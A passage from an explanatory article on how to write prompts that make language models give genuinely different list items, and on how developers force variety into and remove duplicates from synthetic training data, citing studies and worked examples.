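Tests of other impossible requests suggest that results depend heavily on the subject. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models coding requests that nobody could fulfil. Stronger models hedged more often, but even the largest ones made things up on 87% of prompts about nonexistent packages for npm, a library of JavaScript code, compared with 15% for nonexistent Java interfaces. Wording may also matter, since *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) found that models were less accurate about false claims when the question presupposed them more strongly. That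 study did not test requests for lists, but "list the 15 solutions" presupposes that 15 exist, unlike "list up to 15".

### A reason for stopping

A model that is allowed to give fewer than N answers may stop too early, so a short list is weak evidence that no more answers exist. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that models that are good at judging whether an item belongs to a set still leave out valid members when they list the set. In *HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems, listing too few or too many cases accounted for 50% to 64% of each model's errors.

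Asking for a reason makes the claim easier to check. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) argues that without a predefined skeleton, a model has no principled way to tell whether its list is complete, so it misses and repeats items. For the necklaces, the number of black beads provides such a skeleton. There is one necklace each with zero, one, three and four black beads, and two with two black beads, which are either side by side or opposite each other. A reader can check that these cases cover everything, so the list can stop at six.

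No such argument exists for product ideas. A model can truthfully report, at most, that its recent attempts produced only variations on earlier items. That is a good reason to end the list, but it doesn't show that no different ideas remain, and the instruction should not push the model to claim that none do.

### Scoring a short list

Permission is worth little if the scoring contradicts it. Suppose a list gains one point for each different correct item and loses *c* points for each copy or wrong item. If another item has probability *q* of being new and correct, adding it raises the expected score when

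*q* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If *c* is 0, padding never lowers the score, so it is worthwhile if an extra item has any chance of being new and correct. If *c* is 1, adding an item raises the expected score only if the item is more likely than not to be new and correct. A list of all 12 solutions to the queens problem then scores 12, and the same list with three rotated copies added scores 9. A list that stops after six solutions scores 6, so stopping early also lowers the score.

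*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) suggests a stricter standard for open-ended answers, which counts a response as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods. A list of twelve correct boards and three invalid ones would then fail. The scorer would also have to check for copies, because a rotated copy is still a valid solution and a list padded with them would otherwise pass.

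## How should an instruction say what "different" means?

Permission to give a short list is one of seven parts of a complete distinctness clause. Leaving out any part would let copies into the list.

| Part of the clause | Padding it prevents |
|---|---|
| what counts as one item | one idea split over several lines |
| the respect in which items must differ | items that differ only in some other way, such as wording |
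| differences that do not count | renamed, reordered or resized copies |
| one pair that counts as different and one that does not | a strained reading of the rule |
| whether each item must differ from all the others or only from the one before | two ideas that take turns |
| what to do when the different items run out | copies and wrong answers that fill the remaining places |
| a line with each item that names what is new | copies that a reader would overlook |

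The most important part of the instruction is the respect in which items must differ, because the other parts only make it more precise. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) mentions two product ideas from a language model, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope. Both have sensors, tracking and an app. A company deciding what equipment to make would count these as two ideas, but a company looking for new technology would count them as one. Adding "for different kinds of exercise" or "with different technology" to the request tells the model which count to use.

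The example pairs should be close to the border between "same" and "different". A kettlebell and a diet plan are obviously different, so that pair adds nothing to the rule. Two very similar items that still count as different are more useful, as are two less similar items that still count as the same.

"Give me another, different one" does not specify what the new item must differ from. If it only has to differ from the item before it, a list that alternates between A and B forever satisfies the rule. That rule may be enough for planning a month of dinners, but someone who wants ideas or tests usually needs every item to differ from all the others.

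The line with each item should be a label rather than an argument that the item is new, since a model can argue plausibly that almost anything is new. Labels such as "repairs" and "storage" are easy to compare, and if two items have the same label, one is a copy of the other.

### Business ideas

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop starts with this request:

> Give me ten different ideas for earning money in winter.

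A version with all seven parts might read:

> List up to ten ways for a bicycle shop to earn money in winter. Each item is one thing that customers pay for. Two items are different only if customers pay for different things. A new name, price, slogan or group of customers does not make an item different. For example, bicycle repairs and bicycle storage are different, but repairs for students and a winter check-up for commuters are the same. Every item must differ from all the others, not only from the one above it. If you run out of different items, stop and say how many you found. After each item, name what the customer pays for in at most four words.

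The cheapest way to pad this list is to divide one service into smaller ones. Brake repairs, gear repairs and wheel repairs are all different things to pay for, and their labels differ too. The owner can close this gap with another sentence:

> Two items are the same if the same staff, space and equipment would serve both.

One mechanic in one workshop can do all three repairs, so they now count as one item. The new rule may not be transitive, but that doesn't matter here because the clause compares every pair.

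Yoga, Pilates and dance classes in the showroom would still count as three items, because each needs a different teacher. The owner could add that all classes count as one item, but the list could probably be padded in a similar way with another kind of service. At some point, deleting two lines from the list takes less time than improving the clause.

### Test inputs

A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. A tester might ask:

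> Write ten different test inputs for a leap-year program.

With a distinctness clause, the request becomes:

> Write up to ten tests for a program that checks whether a year from 1600 to 3000 is a leap year. Each test is one year with the correct answer. Two tests are different only if some mistake in the program would make one fail and the other pass. For example, 1900 and 2023 are different, because only 1900 fails if the program ignores the exception for centuries. 2021 and 2023 are not different, because a larger or smaller number is not enough by itself. Every test must differ from all the others. If you run out, stop and say so. Next to each test, name the mistake it catches.

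This looks strict, but for any two years one can imagine a program that is wrong about only one of them. The years 2001 to 2010 therefore satisfy the main rule as ten different tests, with labels such as "the program gets 2001 wrong". Only the example of 2021 and 2023 suggests that something is amiss. The tester can replace the main rule with this one:

> Each test must catch a mistake that no earlier test catches. The mistake must be either leaving out one condition of the leap-year rule or getting one of its numbers wrong.

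The years 2024, 2022, 1900 and 2000 all qualify in that order, and 2023 would not qualify after them. For example, 2022 catches a program that tests for divisibility by 2 instead of 4, and 2000 catches one that leaves out the exception for multiples of 400.

The new rule still admits 2280, which catches a program that checks for divisibility by 95 instead of 100. Nobody is likely to make that mistake, but the label at least makes it easy to see that the reason for including 2280 is weak. A rule that didn't count wrong numbers in the program as mistakes would exclude 2280, but a list could then use 2023 instead of 2022 and miss a program that treats every even year as a leap year.

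### Small graphs

A tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. Suppose a student asks:

> Give me eight different trees.

The full request might be:

> List up to eight trees, no two of them the same. Write each tree as a list of edges between numbered points. Two trees are the same if renaming the points of one gives the other. The order of the edges and the position of the points do not matter. For example, the tree 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 is the same as 1–3, 3–2, 2–4 but different from 1–2, 1–3, 1–4. If there are fewer than eight, stop and explain why there are no more. With each tree, give the number of edges at each point.

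Paths with two to nine points satisfy every sentence. Like the trivially extended copies discussed earlier, they pass an exact test, but the student learns little from seeing a path grow longer. If the student adds that every tree must have exactly six points, only one path can appear.

There are exactly six such trees, so the list can no longer reach eight. Grouping the trees by the number of edges in their longest path makes the count easy to check. One tree has a longest path of five edges, two have four, two have three, and one has two.

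The line with each tree is also a problem. Attaching a sixth point to the second point of a five-point path gives a different tree from attaching it to the middle point, but both trees have degrees 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. A reader who compared only the degrees would take them for copies. The student can drop the line and have software compute a canonical form from the edges. This will expose any padding, because a seventh item must be either a copy or not a tree on six points.

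### Evidence that the wording matters

Jain and colleagues tested the effect of specifying in a request which kind of difference matters. They gave five models 344 prompts and collected five answers to each, either in one list or by asking again after every answer. Some requests asked only for "different" responses. Others included a sentence suited to the type of task. For mathematics problems, this sentence asked for a different problem-solving strategy in each solution.

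They report that the general request did not produce different strategies, while asking specifically for different strategies produced about two or three strategies across five solutions. The gain varied widely between models, as these averages show.

| Model and method | "Different" only | Strategy named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asking again | 1.24 | 1.31 |
| Mistral-7B, asking again | 1.49 | 1.76 |
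| Claude Sonnet 4, one list | 1.31 | 1.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asking again | 1.38 | 2.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one list | 1.92 | 2.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, asking again | 2.22 | 3.11 |

Language models counted the strategies, and the human check described earlier did not cover mathematics. The counting rule grouped solutions linked by a chain of matches into one strategy. This gives the lowest of the counts described earlier, so another rule might have given a higher count.

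Asking for different "strategies" also allows padding. Jain and colleagues illustrate two different strategies with the equation 2⁸ = 4ˣ. One solution writes 4 as 2² and compares the exponents. The other takes natural logarithms of both sides, but it also needs 4 = 2² to reach 8 = 2*x*. A model could presumably add solutions that use logarithms to base 10, base 3 and so on. The instruction could prevent this by stating that solutions with the same key step count as one.

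On questions with one correct answer, GPT-4o gave about two different answers out of five in response to the general requests, 1.94 in a list and 2.19 when asked again. The requests probably did not cause this, because it gave 2.11 in separate conversations that did not ask for variety. It was probably guessing, since nearly all these questions came from a collection of obscure facts on which it is right less than 40% of the time. Claude and Gemini gave between 1.15 and 1.60 different answers to the general requests.

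When the instruction said that there was one correct answer and it should stay the same, GPT-4o's lists contained exactly one distinct answer on average. An answer repeated consistently can still be wrong, because five copies of a wrong answer also count as one.

Specifying the kind of difference helped more with creative writing. Claude's average rose from 3.05 to 4.20 different answers in a list, and from 2.98 to 4.62 when asked again. But both the instruction and the judges' definition mentioned tone, so a model could score higher by retelling the same plot in a new tone. The three larger models didn't need the extra words for requests such as "Name one Spanish-speaking country", because they already gave almost five different answers out of five.

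### One list, one at a time or separate requests

A clause asking for different answers can only prevent copies of answers the model can see. Zhang and colleagues compared prompting methods by collecting eight answers to each of 100 prompts from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. In separate conversations, rewording the prompt each time helped only slightly, as did a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) that described the model as "a producer of unique answers".

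Asking for a different answer while showing the models all the earlier ones worked much better. All three models then gave answers roughly as varied as those of the eight researchers themselves. That is a modest standard, since all eight worked or studied at the same university and might give less varied answers than the general public.

The system prompt's weak effect makes sense, since a model told to be unusual in eight separate conversations may give the same unusual answer every time.

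In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of getting several solutions to school mathematics problems: making separate requests, asking for one list, and asking for one solution at a time while showing the earlier ones. They measured variety as the share of arithmetic steps in each set of solutions that were distinct. The table shows results for two of the five models.

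| Model and method | Solutions found | Accuracy | Distinct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, separate requests | 4.23 | 0.91 | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B, one list | 2.81 | 0.90 | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B, one at a time | 4.87 | 0.91 | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B, separate requests | 4.90 | 0.94 | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B, one list | 3.58 | 0.92 | 57% |
| Qwen3-14B, one at a time | 4.96 | 0.73 | 59% |

The measure favours lists, because the list prompt did not say how many solutions to write and the models wrote fewer. If no step repeats within a solution, three identical solutions score 33% and five score 20%. Comparing separate requests with asking for one solution at a time is fairer, since both produced between four and five solutions.

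When the larger model wrote one solution at a time, its solutions were more varied but much less accurate. Troshin and colleagues note that failures to extract the answers may explain part of such losses. Wrong calculations can also raise the diversity score, because they add steps that no correct solution contains. The prompt included the words "must be different" but no requirement that the new solution be correct. An instruction that asks for different solutions should therefore specify that wrong answers do not count.

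Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with open-ended questions. They collected 50 answers per question from each of 18 models, using prompts that asked for one answer, two different answers or all the answers the model could think of. When a model was picked at random for each question, these prompts gave an average of 13.7, 18.3 and 27.8 different answers, respectively. Average quality, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 4.9, 4.5 and 3.7, respectively. Within a list, later answers tended to be worse than earlier ones.

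On a smaller set of questions, answers in lists were also only about a third as long as single answers. Someone who needs detailed proposals may do better to ask for a list of short ideas first and then request each proposal separately.

### Adding probabilities, personas or a revision step

In verbalized sampling, the prompt asks for several answers and a probability for each. This might seem to suit models that can describe a distribution better than they can draw from it. Liu and colleagues compared it with an ordinary request for a list, scoring each by the total quality of all the different answers divided by the best possible score.

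With 50 answers to open-ended questions, GPT-4o scored 11.0% on the plain request and 8.7% when it also had to give probabilities. When the instruction was in the system prompt, as in the original version of verbalized sampling, it scored 7.3% with or without probabilities. The differences were smaller for Llama-3.1-8B. Asking for probabilities lowered its score from 10.0% to 9.2% when the instruction was in the user's message and raised it from 8.9% to 9.1% when it was in the system prompt.

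The technique helped Llama more clearly on questions with a fixed set of answers, such as countries in North America, where using it in the system prompt raised the share of answers found from 72% to 79%. Overall, these results give little reason to prefer it to a plain list. A probability also doesn't define when two answers are the same.

Deng and colleagues tested two other additions by asking for ten ideas for fitness products in each of many independent sessions. They argue that the ideas lack variety because different sessions start from the same typical ideas and because early ideas within a session influence later ones. For example, after suggesting a device that tracks progress, the AI may suggest several more devices with sensors and feedback.

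To vary the starting points, the researchers gave the model personas based on ordinary people, such as a college student who loves Zumba. They predicted that these would work better than famous innovators such as Steve Jobs and Elon Musk, who often appear together in texts. The personas made the sessions differ more from one another, but they also made the ideas within each session more alike, presumably because the same persona stayed in the model's context throughout.

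The remedy was the step-by-step method Meincke and colleagues had used with GPT-4, in which the model revises short titles before it writes the full ideas. Combining this method with ordinary personas gave the most variety, more than human participants produced. Deng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o, but they report that the results also held for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

They measured variety by sorting ideas according to features of the product instead of comparing embeddings. They point out that two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a cosine similarity of only 0.37 because they were worded differently, while the smart kettlebell and jump rope scored 0.71. Comparisons based on embeddings may therefore exaggerate how much more varied human ideas are than AI ideas.

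A clause defining "different" fits naturally in the revision step, where the model can use it to compare ten titles and replace any duplicates before writing the full descriptions. Personas are mainly useful for collecting ideas from several sessions, and the clause then has to apply to the combined list.

### Exclusions or purpose?

An instruction can list every difference that does not count, or it can state what the answers are for and leave the judgement to the model. A list of exclusions lets software or another person check the answers, and it makes violations harder to excuse. But such a list can become long, as the bicycle shop example shows. Stating the purpose takes fewer words and covers padding that nobody foresaw. "I will choose two of these to try next month" gives the model a good reason to leave out both brake repairs and gear repairs, although the model may apply that purpose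 too loosely.

None of these experiments compares the two approaches directly. The most relevant result is Jain and colleagues' finding that naming the respect in which answers should differ helps. Their instructions did this in a sentence or two, without a long list of exclusions or any explanation of what the answers were for. The finding supports being specific, but it does not show that more exclusions would help further.

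The same experiment shows the risk of being specific about the wrong thing. For requests with several correct answers, the longer instruction reduced the average number of different answers in Llama's lists from 4.94 to 4.25. Llama had to identify the type of task itself and often got it wrong, so some of its instructions probably described the wrong type of task.

Some indirect evidence supports stating the purpose. Jain and colleagues' annotators mostly agreed about which answers were different, whether or not they had detailed definitions. This shows that people can apply a general standard, but not that a model will apply one while writing its own list. The "unique answers" prompt is weak evidence against relying on a model's judgement, because the prompt gave no purpose and the model could not see its other answers.

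Exact rules are clearly better for graphs and other items that software can compare, because one sentence can say that a renamed copy counts as the same item. For ideas, it is sensible to start by stating the purpose and how the items must differ, and by giving one pair that counts as different and one that doesn't. The person asking can then read the first list and add an exclusion for any padding in it.

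## How is variety forced when models write training instructions?

Developers often need far more items than one list can hold. For example, they may have one model write a million tasks to train another to follow instructions. Suppose a prompt returns ten different tasks each time it is run. Running it 100,000 times gives a million tasks, but if the model can produce only 20,000 different tasks from that prompt, at least 98% of the million are copies. An instruction like "every task must differ from all the others" applies only to the ten tasks within each run.

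In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (Lingo and Chhajer, 2026), GPT-5-mini wrote five exam questions in each of 200 separate runs. The first 30 runs gave distinct questions, but by run 50 the same question structures recurred with small changes. In the last 50 runs, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates (cosine similarity above 0.85) of questions from the first 50. The problem depends heavily on the subject, as the share was only 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging.

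### Six older strategies

The strategies in this part predate 2025 and are mostly of historical interest, although newer methods build on them. The examples all use the task "Write an email asking a landlord to repair a heater."

*Earlier tasks as examples.* In *Self-Instruct* (2022), a model extends a pool of tasks. Each prompt shows some tasks from the pool and asks for new ones:

> Task 1: Write an email asking a landlord to repair a heater. Task 2: Put these dates in order. Task 3:

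Software discards new tasks that closely match old ones and adds the rest to the pool, where they can serve as examples later. The pool started with 175 handwritten tasks, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC* that the Alpaca project later turned 175 seed tasks into 52,000, about 300 for each. They object that such methods stay close to the patterns of their seeds.

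Evol-Instruct, the method behind *WizardLM* (2023), rewrites existing tasks step by step into more complex ones. If the task is to write an email, for example, the prompt "Make this task harder" might add an 80-word limit. The model can also be prompted to write a different kind of task.

To build an attribute grid, a developer lists values for several attributes and writes one prompt for each combination, such as "Type: email. Topic: housing. Difficulty: easy." With 10 types, 20 topics and 5 levels of difficulty, the grid has 1,000 cells. A million tasks spread evenly over the grid is 1,000 per cell, and duplicates reappear within cells. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment* used a simple version of this method, removing duplicate topics and then prompting a model for instructions of a given type on a given topic.

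To build a *topic tree*, a model divides a subject into smaller ones, divides those again, and so on. Each topic at the lowest level supplies a prompt, such as "Write a task about home, renting, repairs." With ten branches at every level, six levels give a million prompts.

One method is to put a persona, a description of a person, in the prompt, as in "Write a request that a nurse on night shifts might make." The best-known collection of personas is Persona Hub, from Tencent AI Lab. *Polypersona* (2025) describes it as a billion personas drawn from web data, though the public release has 200,000, according to *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). *DeepPersona* (2025) argues that synthetic personas in general are often shallow. If a nurse and a baker differ only in their job titles, the model is likely to write similar tasks for both.

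One way to force variety is to start from real text. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model write instructions for existing web pages, as in "Write the request that this page answers." Developers can also start from real users' questions, but users repeat one another too. Zhu and colleagues collected 1.92 million conversations from seven datasets and kept 690,000 after removing copies, incomplete conversations and those not in English.

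Each strategy relies on its own notion of sameness and lets through a different kind of copy.

| Strategy | Two tasks count as different if | A copy that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier tasks as examples | their wording doesn't match closely | a message to "the owner of your flat" about "a cold radiator" |
| Rewriting | one makes a demand that the other doesn't | the same email in at most 80 words |
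| Attribute grid | they fill different cells | the same email, labelled "easy" and "medium" |
| Topic tree | they come from different ends of the tree | the same email under "repairs" and "letters of complaint" |
| Personas | different people would ask for them | the same email for a nurse and a baker |
| Real text | they come from different documents | the same email from two web pages on tenants' rights |

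Methods based on grids, trees, personas and documents all compare the prompts used to generate tasks rather than the tasks themselves. A million different prompts may therefore produce far fewer than a million different tasks.

### Adding a user and a motive to a document

Zhu and colleagues tried to get more out of each document with a method they call attributed grounding. They assume that a real question arises from some background knowledge, a person, and a reason for asking.

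One method began by working backwards from 29,000 demanding questions by real users. For each question, software searched the web for a related page, and a model described someone who might have read that page and then asked the question. These reconstructions served as examples for Llama-3-8B, which received a new web page, generated a user and a motive, and then wrote that user's question.

One page described a genetic test for thyroid samples. The model invented a medical researcher who was developing a diagnostic tool and knew the limits of current tests. The resulting question was how to design a tool that checks for several mutations at once and avoids a particular weakness of the existing method. A prompt with only the page might have produced "Summarise this article", which would fit any page.

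Under this method, two questions count as different if the page, person or motive used to write them differs. A second page about thyroid tests, with a doctor in place of the researcher, could still lead to nearly the same question. To limit this, Zhu and colleagues sorted the questions by topic and kept the highest-scoring ones in each, for a final collection of one million. This keeps a popular topic from dominating the collection, but it doesn't compare the questions within a topic.

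### Why rejecting copies does not lead to new ground

Any of these strategies can be combined with a filter that compares each new task with those already accepted and rejects near-duplicates. The filter acts after the model has written the task, so it doesn't change what the model is likely to write next.

Suppose the accepted tasks, and everything the filter would treat as a copy of them, make up a share *a* of the model's output for a given prompt. The next task is new with probability 1 − *a*, so finding a new one takes 1/(1 − *a*) attempts on average. If *a* is 0.9, that is ten attempts. The filter doesn't change the relative probabilities of the tasks that are still new. If the model writes a task about keeping a ship's log once in 100,000 attempts, it will still do so at that rate however many landlord emails the filter has rejected.

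Changing the prompt changes how likely each answer is. "Write a task for a ship's officer" could make the ship's log one of the most likely answers. Rejection keeps copies out of the collection, but new kinds of tasks have to come from changes to the prompt. In Self-Instruct, the filter indirectly affects what the model writes, because accepted tasks return as examples in later prompts, but the model may imitate those examples instead of moving away from them.

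### Changing the prompt as the collection grows

Dynamic Context Evolution, the method Lingo and Chhajer propose, combines filters with prompts that depend on what the collection already contains. It has three parts:

1. The model estimates how likely another model would be to produce each idea, and software discards ideas with an estimate of 0.10 or more as too obvious.
2. Software discards any idea whose cosine similarity to an accepted idea exceeds 0.85.
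3. Before each run, software writes a new prompt from the ten latest ideas, five ideas from the most crowded regions, and the number of ideas in each category.

A shortened prompt might read:

> Write five packaging ideas. Do not repeat kelp-fibre panels or cooling wraps. Avoid mushroom-based materials. At least half must concern temperature control, which has only two ideas so far.

This prompt targets gaps, and the next three runs use other approaches. One reverses an assumption behind recent ideas, for example that people throw packaging away. Another asks what a designer from an unrelated industry would do, and the third sets an extreme constraint, such as requiring the packaging to cost nothing.

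To measure whether ideas stay varied, Lingo and Chhajer give idea *i* the score

(1 − *P*ᵢ) × (1 − *s*ᵢ)

where *P*ᵢ is the model's estimate of how obvious the idea is and *s*ᵢ is its highest similarity to any accepted idea. An idea with *P* = 0.03 and *s* = 0.70 scores 0.97 × 0.30, or 0.29. An idea has to be both surprising and unlike the others to score well. Retained diversity is the average score in the last run divided by the average in the first. The collapse rate is the share of ideas from the last 50 runs that are near-duplicates of ideas from the first 50.

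The table shows the results for packaging ideas, averaged where Lingo and Chhajer repeated the whole experiment.

| Method | Repetitions | Retained diversity | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 3 | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| Obviousness filter | 2 | 22.4% | 3.2% |
| Obviousness and copy filters | 3 | 22.1% | 0% |
| Both filters and changing prompts | 3 | 23.6% | 0% |
| Copy filter | 1 | 26.1% | 0% |
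| Changing prompts | 1 | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| Changing prompts and copy filter | 1 | 25.8% | 0% |

In one repetition, adding the copy filter to the obviousness filter without changing the prompts lowered retained diversity from 23.8% to 18.3%. Lingo and Chhajer cite this as evidence that rejecting copies narrows a collection unless the prompts also steer the model toward other ideas. But the averages in the table differ by only 0.3 percentage points. Retained diversity is also very noisy, because each run has five ideas, so the ratio depends on ten at most. The full method's lead over the plain prompt is not statistically significant.

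Lingo and Chhajer also conclude that the copy filter and the changing prompts prevent collapse only when used together. The table contradicts this, since every method with the copy filter has a collapse rate of zero. This is nearly automatic, because the filter removes exactly the pairs that the collapse rate counts. With a different embedding model, they measured a collapse rate of only 0.8% for the plain prompt, so there was much less collapse to prevent.

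The rejection rates are better evidence than the ratio that changing the prompts helps. The copy filter rejected 30.1% of Claude Haiku 4.5's packaging ideas when the prompts were fixed and 11.0% when they changed. For GPT-5-mini's exam questions, the rate fell from 15.5% to 8.1%. These figures come from one experiment each, but they cover many more ideas than the ratio, and they fit the argument that the model needs a new prompt to produce new ideas.

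The obviousness filter seems to have removed very few ideas. In the two GPT-5-mini packaging experiments with both filters, the copy filter accounts for all the missing ideas. Under the plain prompt, the model had rated 852 of 1,000 ideas at 0.10 or above. Once the prompt asked for ideas below 0.10, the model may have written more surprising ideas or simply given its ideas lower ratings. The second explanation is plausible because the plain-prompt ratings had almost no correlation (−0.065) with an idea's distance from the average idea.

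Targeting gaps also had a problem, because the model chose its own category names. It used 707 of them for 950 ideas, so almost every category looked nearly empty, as happens in an attribute grid whose cells are too small. A fixed list of 20 categories would have shown more clearly where ideas were missing.

The method compares ideas by embedding, so it lets through copies with a similarity score below 0.85. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 increased the number of packaging ideas it rejected from 50 to 131 out of 1,000.

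### Choosing the candidate that adds most

Another approach is to have the model write several candidates and keep the one that adds the most variety. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues, 2026) applies this to training data for models that turn requests into calls to other software. For example, "How much is Apple stock worth?" becomes a call to a price service with the argument AAPL. Ordinary prompts tend to keep producing the same popular companies, cities and currencies.

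Let *D*(*E*) be the diversity of a collection *E* under some measure. The marginal gain of a candidate *c* is

*D*(*E* with *c* added) − *D*(*E*)

For argument values, Greenstein and colleagues group similar values and use the entropy of the groups as *D*. Suppose a collection contains three US dollars and one euro, and each currency is its own group. The entropy is 0.81 bits. Adding another dollar lowers it to 0.72, adding a euro raises it to 0.97, and adding a Kenyan shilling raises it to 1.37. The shilling raises the entropy most, so the software keeps it. The procedure is greedy, meaning it makes the best choice at each step without planning ahead.

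With few values in the collection, even New York and London would look varied. The model therefore lists 25 values, and five of them become candidates. The software treats the other 20 as part of the collection when it calculates the gains, which makes it more likely to choose Nairobi early on.

The model then writes a request to match the chosen call, producing five candidates in each of five rounds. A typical prompt asks for a question about a share price with a different structure from "How much is Apple stock worth?" A second model rejects requests that are unrealistic or don't match the call. Software ranks the rest by their gain on each of eight measures of vocabulary, grammar and meaning, then combines the rankings. Before the next round, a model uses the rankings and the reasons for rejection to write new guidance.

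Some paraphrasing is useful here because the trained model has to recognise the same request in many wordings. Filtering out every request with the same meaning would defeat that purpose. But some of the variety may be useless. One measure of variety is the variance of text length, so padding an old request with irrelevant background can raise its score.

When a request needed several functions, Greenstein and colleagues found that varying the arguments of all of them made implausible combinations too common. They therefore varied the arguments of only one function and had the model choose matching values for the others.

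*VISA* (Zeng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule for instructions about images. For each image, the model writes four candidate instructions, such as a request to describe the scene in three sentences without naming a colour. Software then keeps the candidate that is farthest from its nearest accepted instruction. If accepted instructions lie at angles of 0° and 60°, and the candidates at 10°, 30°, 75° and 110°, the distances to the nearest accepted instruction are 10°, 30°, 15° and 50°, so the software keeps the candidate at 110°.

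This rule needs no threshold, but it also sets no minimum distance. If the candidates lie at 5°, 10°, 55° and 65°, it selects the one at 10°, even though that candidate's cosine similarity to an accepted instruction is 0.98. Greenstein and colleagues' rule has the same weakness, since the candidate with the largest gain may still add almost nothing. A minimum distance or gain would prevent this, but the rules would then sometimes select no instruction.

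VISA also varies the requirements in the instructions. It favours those that are still rare in the collection and those that the model being trained often fails to meet. For each image, a model can propose new types of requirement. Over 126 rounds, the list grew from 76 types to 310, with most of the new types appearing in the early rounds.

Zeng and colleagues report an average cosine distance of 0.977 between pairs of the 15,668 finished instructions. This high average shows that the collection covers a wide range, but it is almost useless for detecting copies. If every instruction had one exact copy in the collection, the average would fall by less than 0.0001, because each instruction would still differ from more than 15,000 others.

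### Does forced variety improve the trained model?

None of these studies trained models on two collections that differ only in variety, so the evidence is indirect. Lingo and Chhajer trained classifiers to predict an idea's category from its text, using the same number of categories for each method. The table shows the classifiers' F1 scores.

| Ideas | Plain prompt | Both filters | Both filters and changing prompts |
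|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | 17.1% | 15.8% | 19.3% |
| Writing prompts | 13.2% | 10.8% | 14.2% |
| Exam questions | 83.8% | 43.5% | 12.7% |

The full method did slightly better on two subjects and far worse on the third. Lingo and Chhajer attribute the poor result to having few usable exam questions, since the full method left 54 for training and the plain prompt left 355. A looser copy filter raised the number to 164 and the score to 44.9%. This supports their explanation, but the score is still far below 83.8%.

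The test also favours repetition. Each classifier was tested on examples from its own collection, so the test for a repetitive collection could include near-copies of the training questions. Such copies may partly explain the plain prompt's high score. For the same reason, the small gains on the other subjects are weak evidence that the varied data would help with new ideas.

Zhu and colleagues' test of attributed grounding is more informative. They trained Llama-3-8B on 100,000 instructions from the full method and, separately, on 100,000 that a larger model had written from examples alone, without documents, users or motives. The model trained on grounded instructions scored 58.3% on school mathematics problems, against 43.8% to 45.3% for the others, and 15.6% on a test of general instructions, against about 10.8%.

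Part of the gain in mathematics came from including documents about mathematics and code. Without those, training on the grounded instructions still gave a score of 50.3%. The remaining advantage could come from variety, from the knowledge in the documents, or from harder questions. Variety didn't help on every test. Zhu and colleagues' collection scored highest of the synthetic datasets on a general measure of diversity, but when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on samples of equal size, the model scored 28.1% on graduate-level science questions with their collection and 33.3% with a less varied dataset.

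Greenstein and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on about 1,800 of their examples and on equally large samples from two existing datasets. On a standard test of function calling, the model trained on their data scored 85.2%, compared with 77.8% and 77.1% for the other two. It was a little worse at recognising requests that no available function could meet, at 92.9% against 95.4% and 97.5%. The overall gain is large, but their examples also listed deliberately confusing alternatives to the right function, which could have improved accuracy on their own. It is also unclear whether the advantage would last with the 20,000 to 60,000 examples in the full versions of the other datasets.

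Zeng and colleagues removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered. Without extra training, Qwen3.5-4B scored 60.8 on following instructions about images. Training on data from a basic pipeline lowered this to 60.2. Repairing failed examples raised it to 61.2, adding the memory of earlier rounds raised it to 63.1, and the full method reached 63.9. The software uses this memory to choose requirements that fill gaps and target the model's weaknesses, so the 1.9-point gain from adding it is not due to variety alone. They did not separately test the effect of choosing the farthest candidate.

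Correct solutions can matter a great deal when models write programming tasks for training. In *CodeEvo* (Sun, Gong and colleagues, 2025), one model planned new tasks from combinations of keywords while another wrote and tested the solutions. The study compared this method with its own version of Evol-Instruct, starting from the same seed tasks. When models with 32 billion parameters wrote the data, training Qwen3-8B on 25,000 Evol-Instruct examples lowered its scores on all nine measures, while training it on 17,000 CodeEvo examples raised six of them. CodeEvo's instructions were more varied, but its solutions had also passed a check that the Evol-Instruct solutions had not. When a stronger model wrote the data, Evol-Instruct raised all nine scores too, so its earlier failure was probably due more to the quality of the examples than to repetition among them.

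## How are copies removed from synthetic data, and when are they worth keeping?

Varied prompts still produce many copies, so developers usually filter a synthetic collection before training on it. For *Fine-T2I*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3 write 44.8 million prompts for image generators, giving it a category, style, length and type of task each time. A filter for near-duplicates left 5.56 million, about one in eight.

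Three kinds of filter are common. CuratorKIT, an open-source library for preparing training data by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), includes all of them. Here is how each one treats this pair of tasks, the second of which is a copy for nearly any purpose:

> Write an email asking a landlord to repair a heater.
>
> Write an email asking your landlord to repair the heater.

### Hashing

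Software first normalises the texts, for example by ignoring capitals, punctuation and extra spaces. It then computes a hash of each text, a number that depends on every character. CuratorKIT uses SHA-256, which gives identical texts the same hash and practically never gives different texts the same one. The software keeps the first text with each hash and deletes the rest.

Like canonical forms, hashes give one definite count without comparing examples in pairs. But this filter misses our pair, because "a landlord" and "your landlord" produce unrelated hashes.

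### MinHash

MinHash estimates how much of their wording two texts share.

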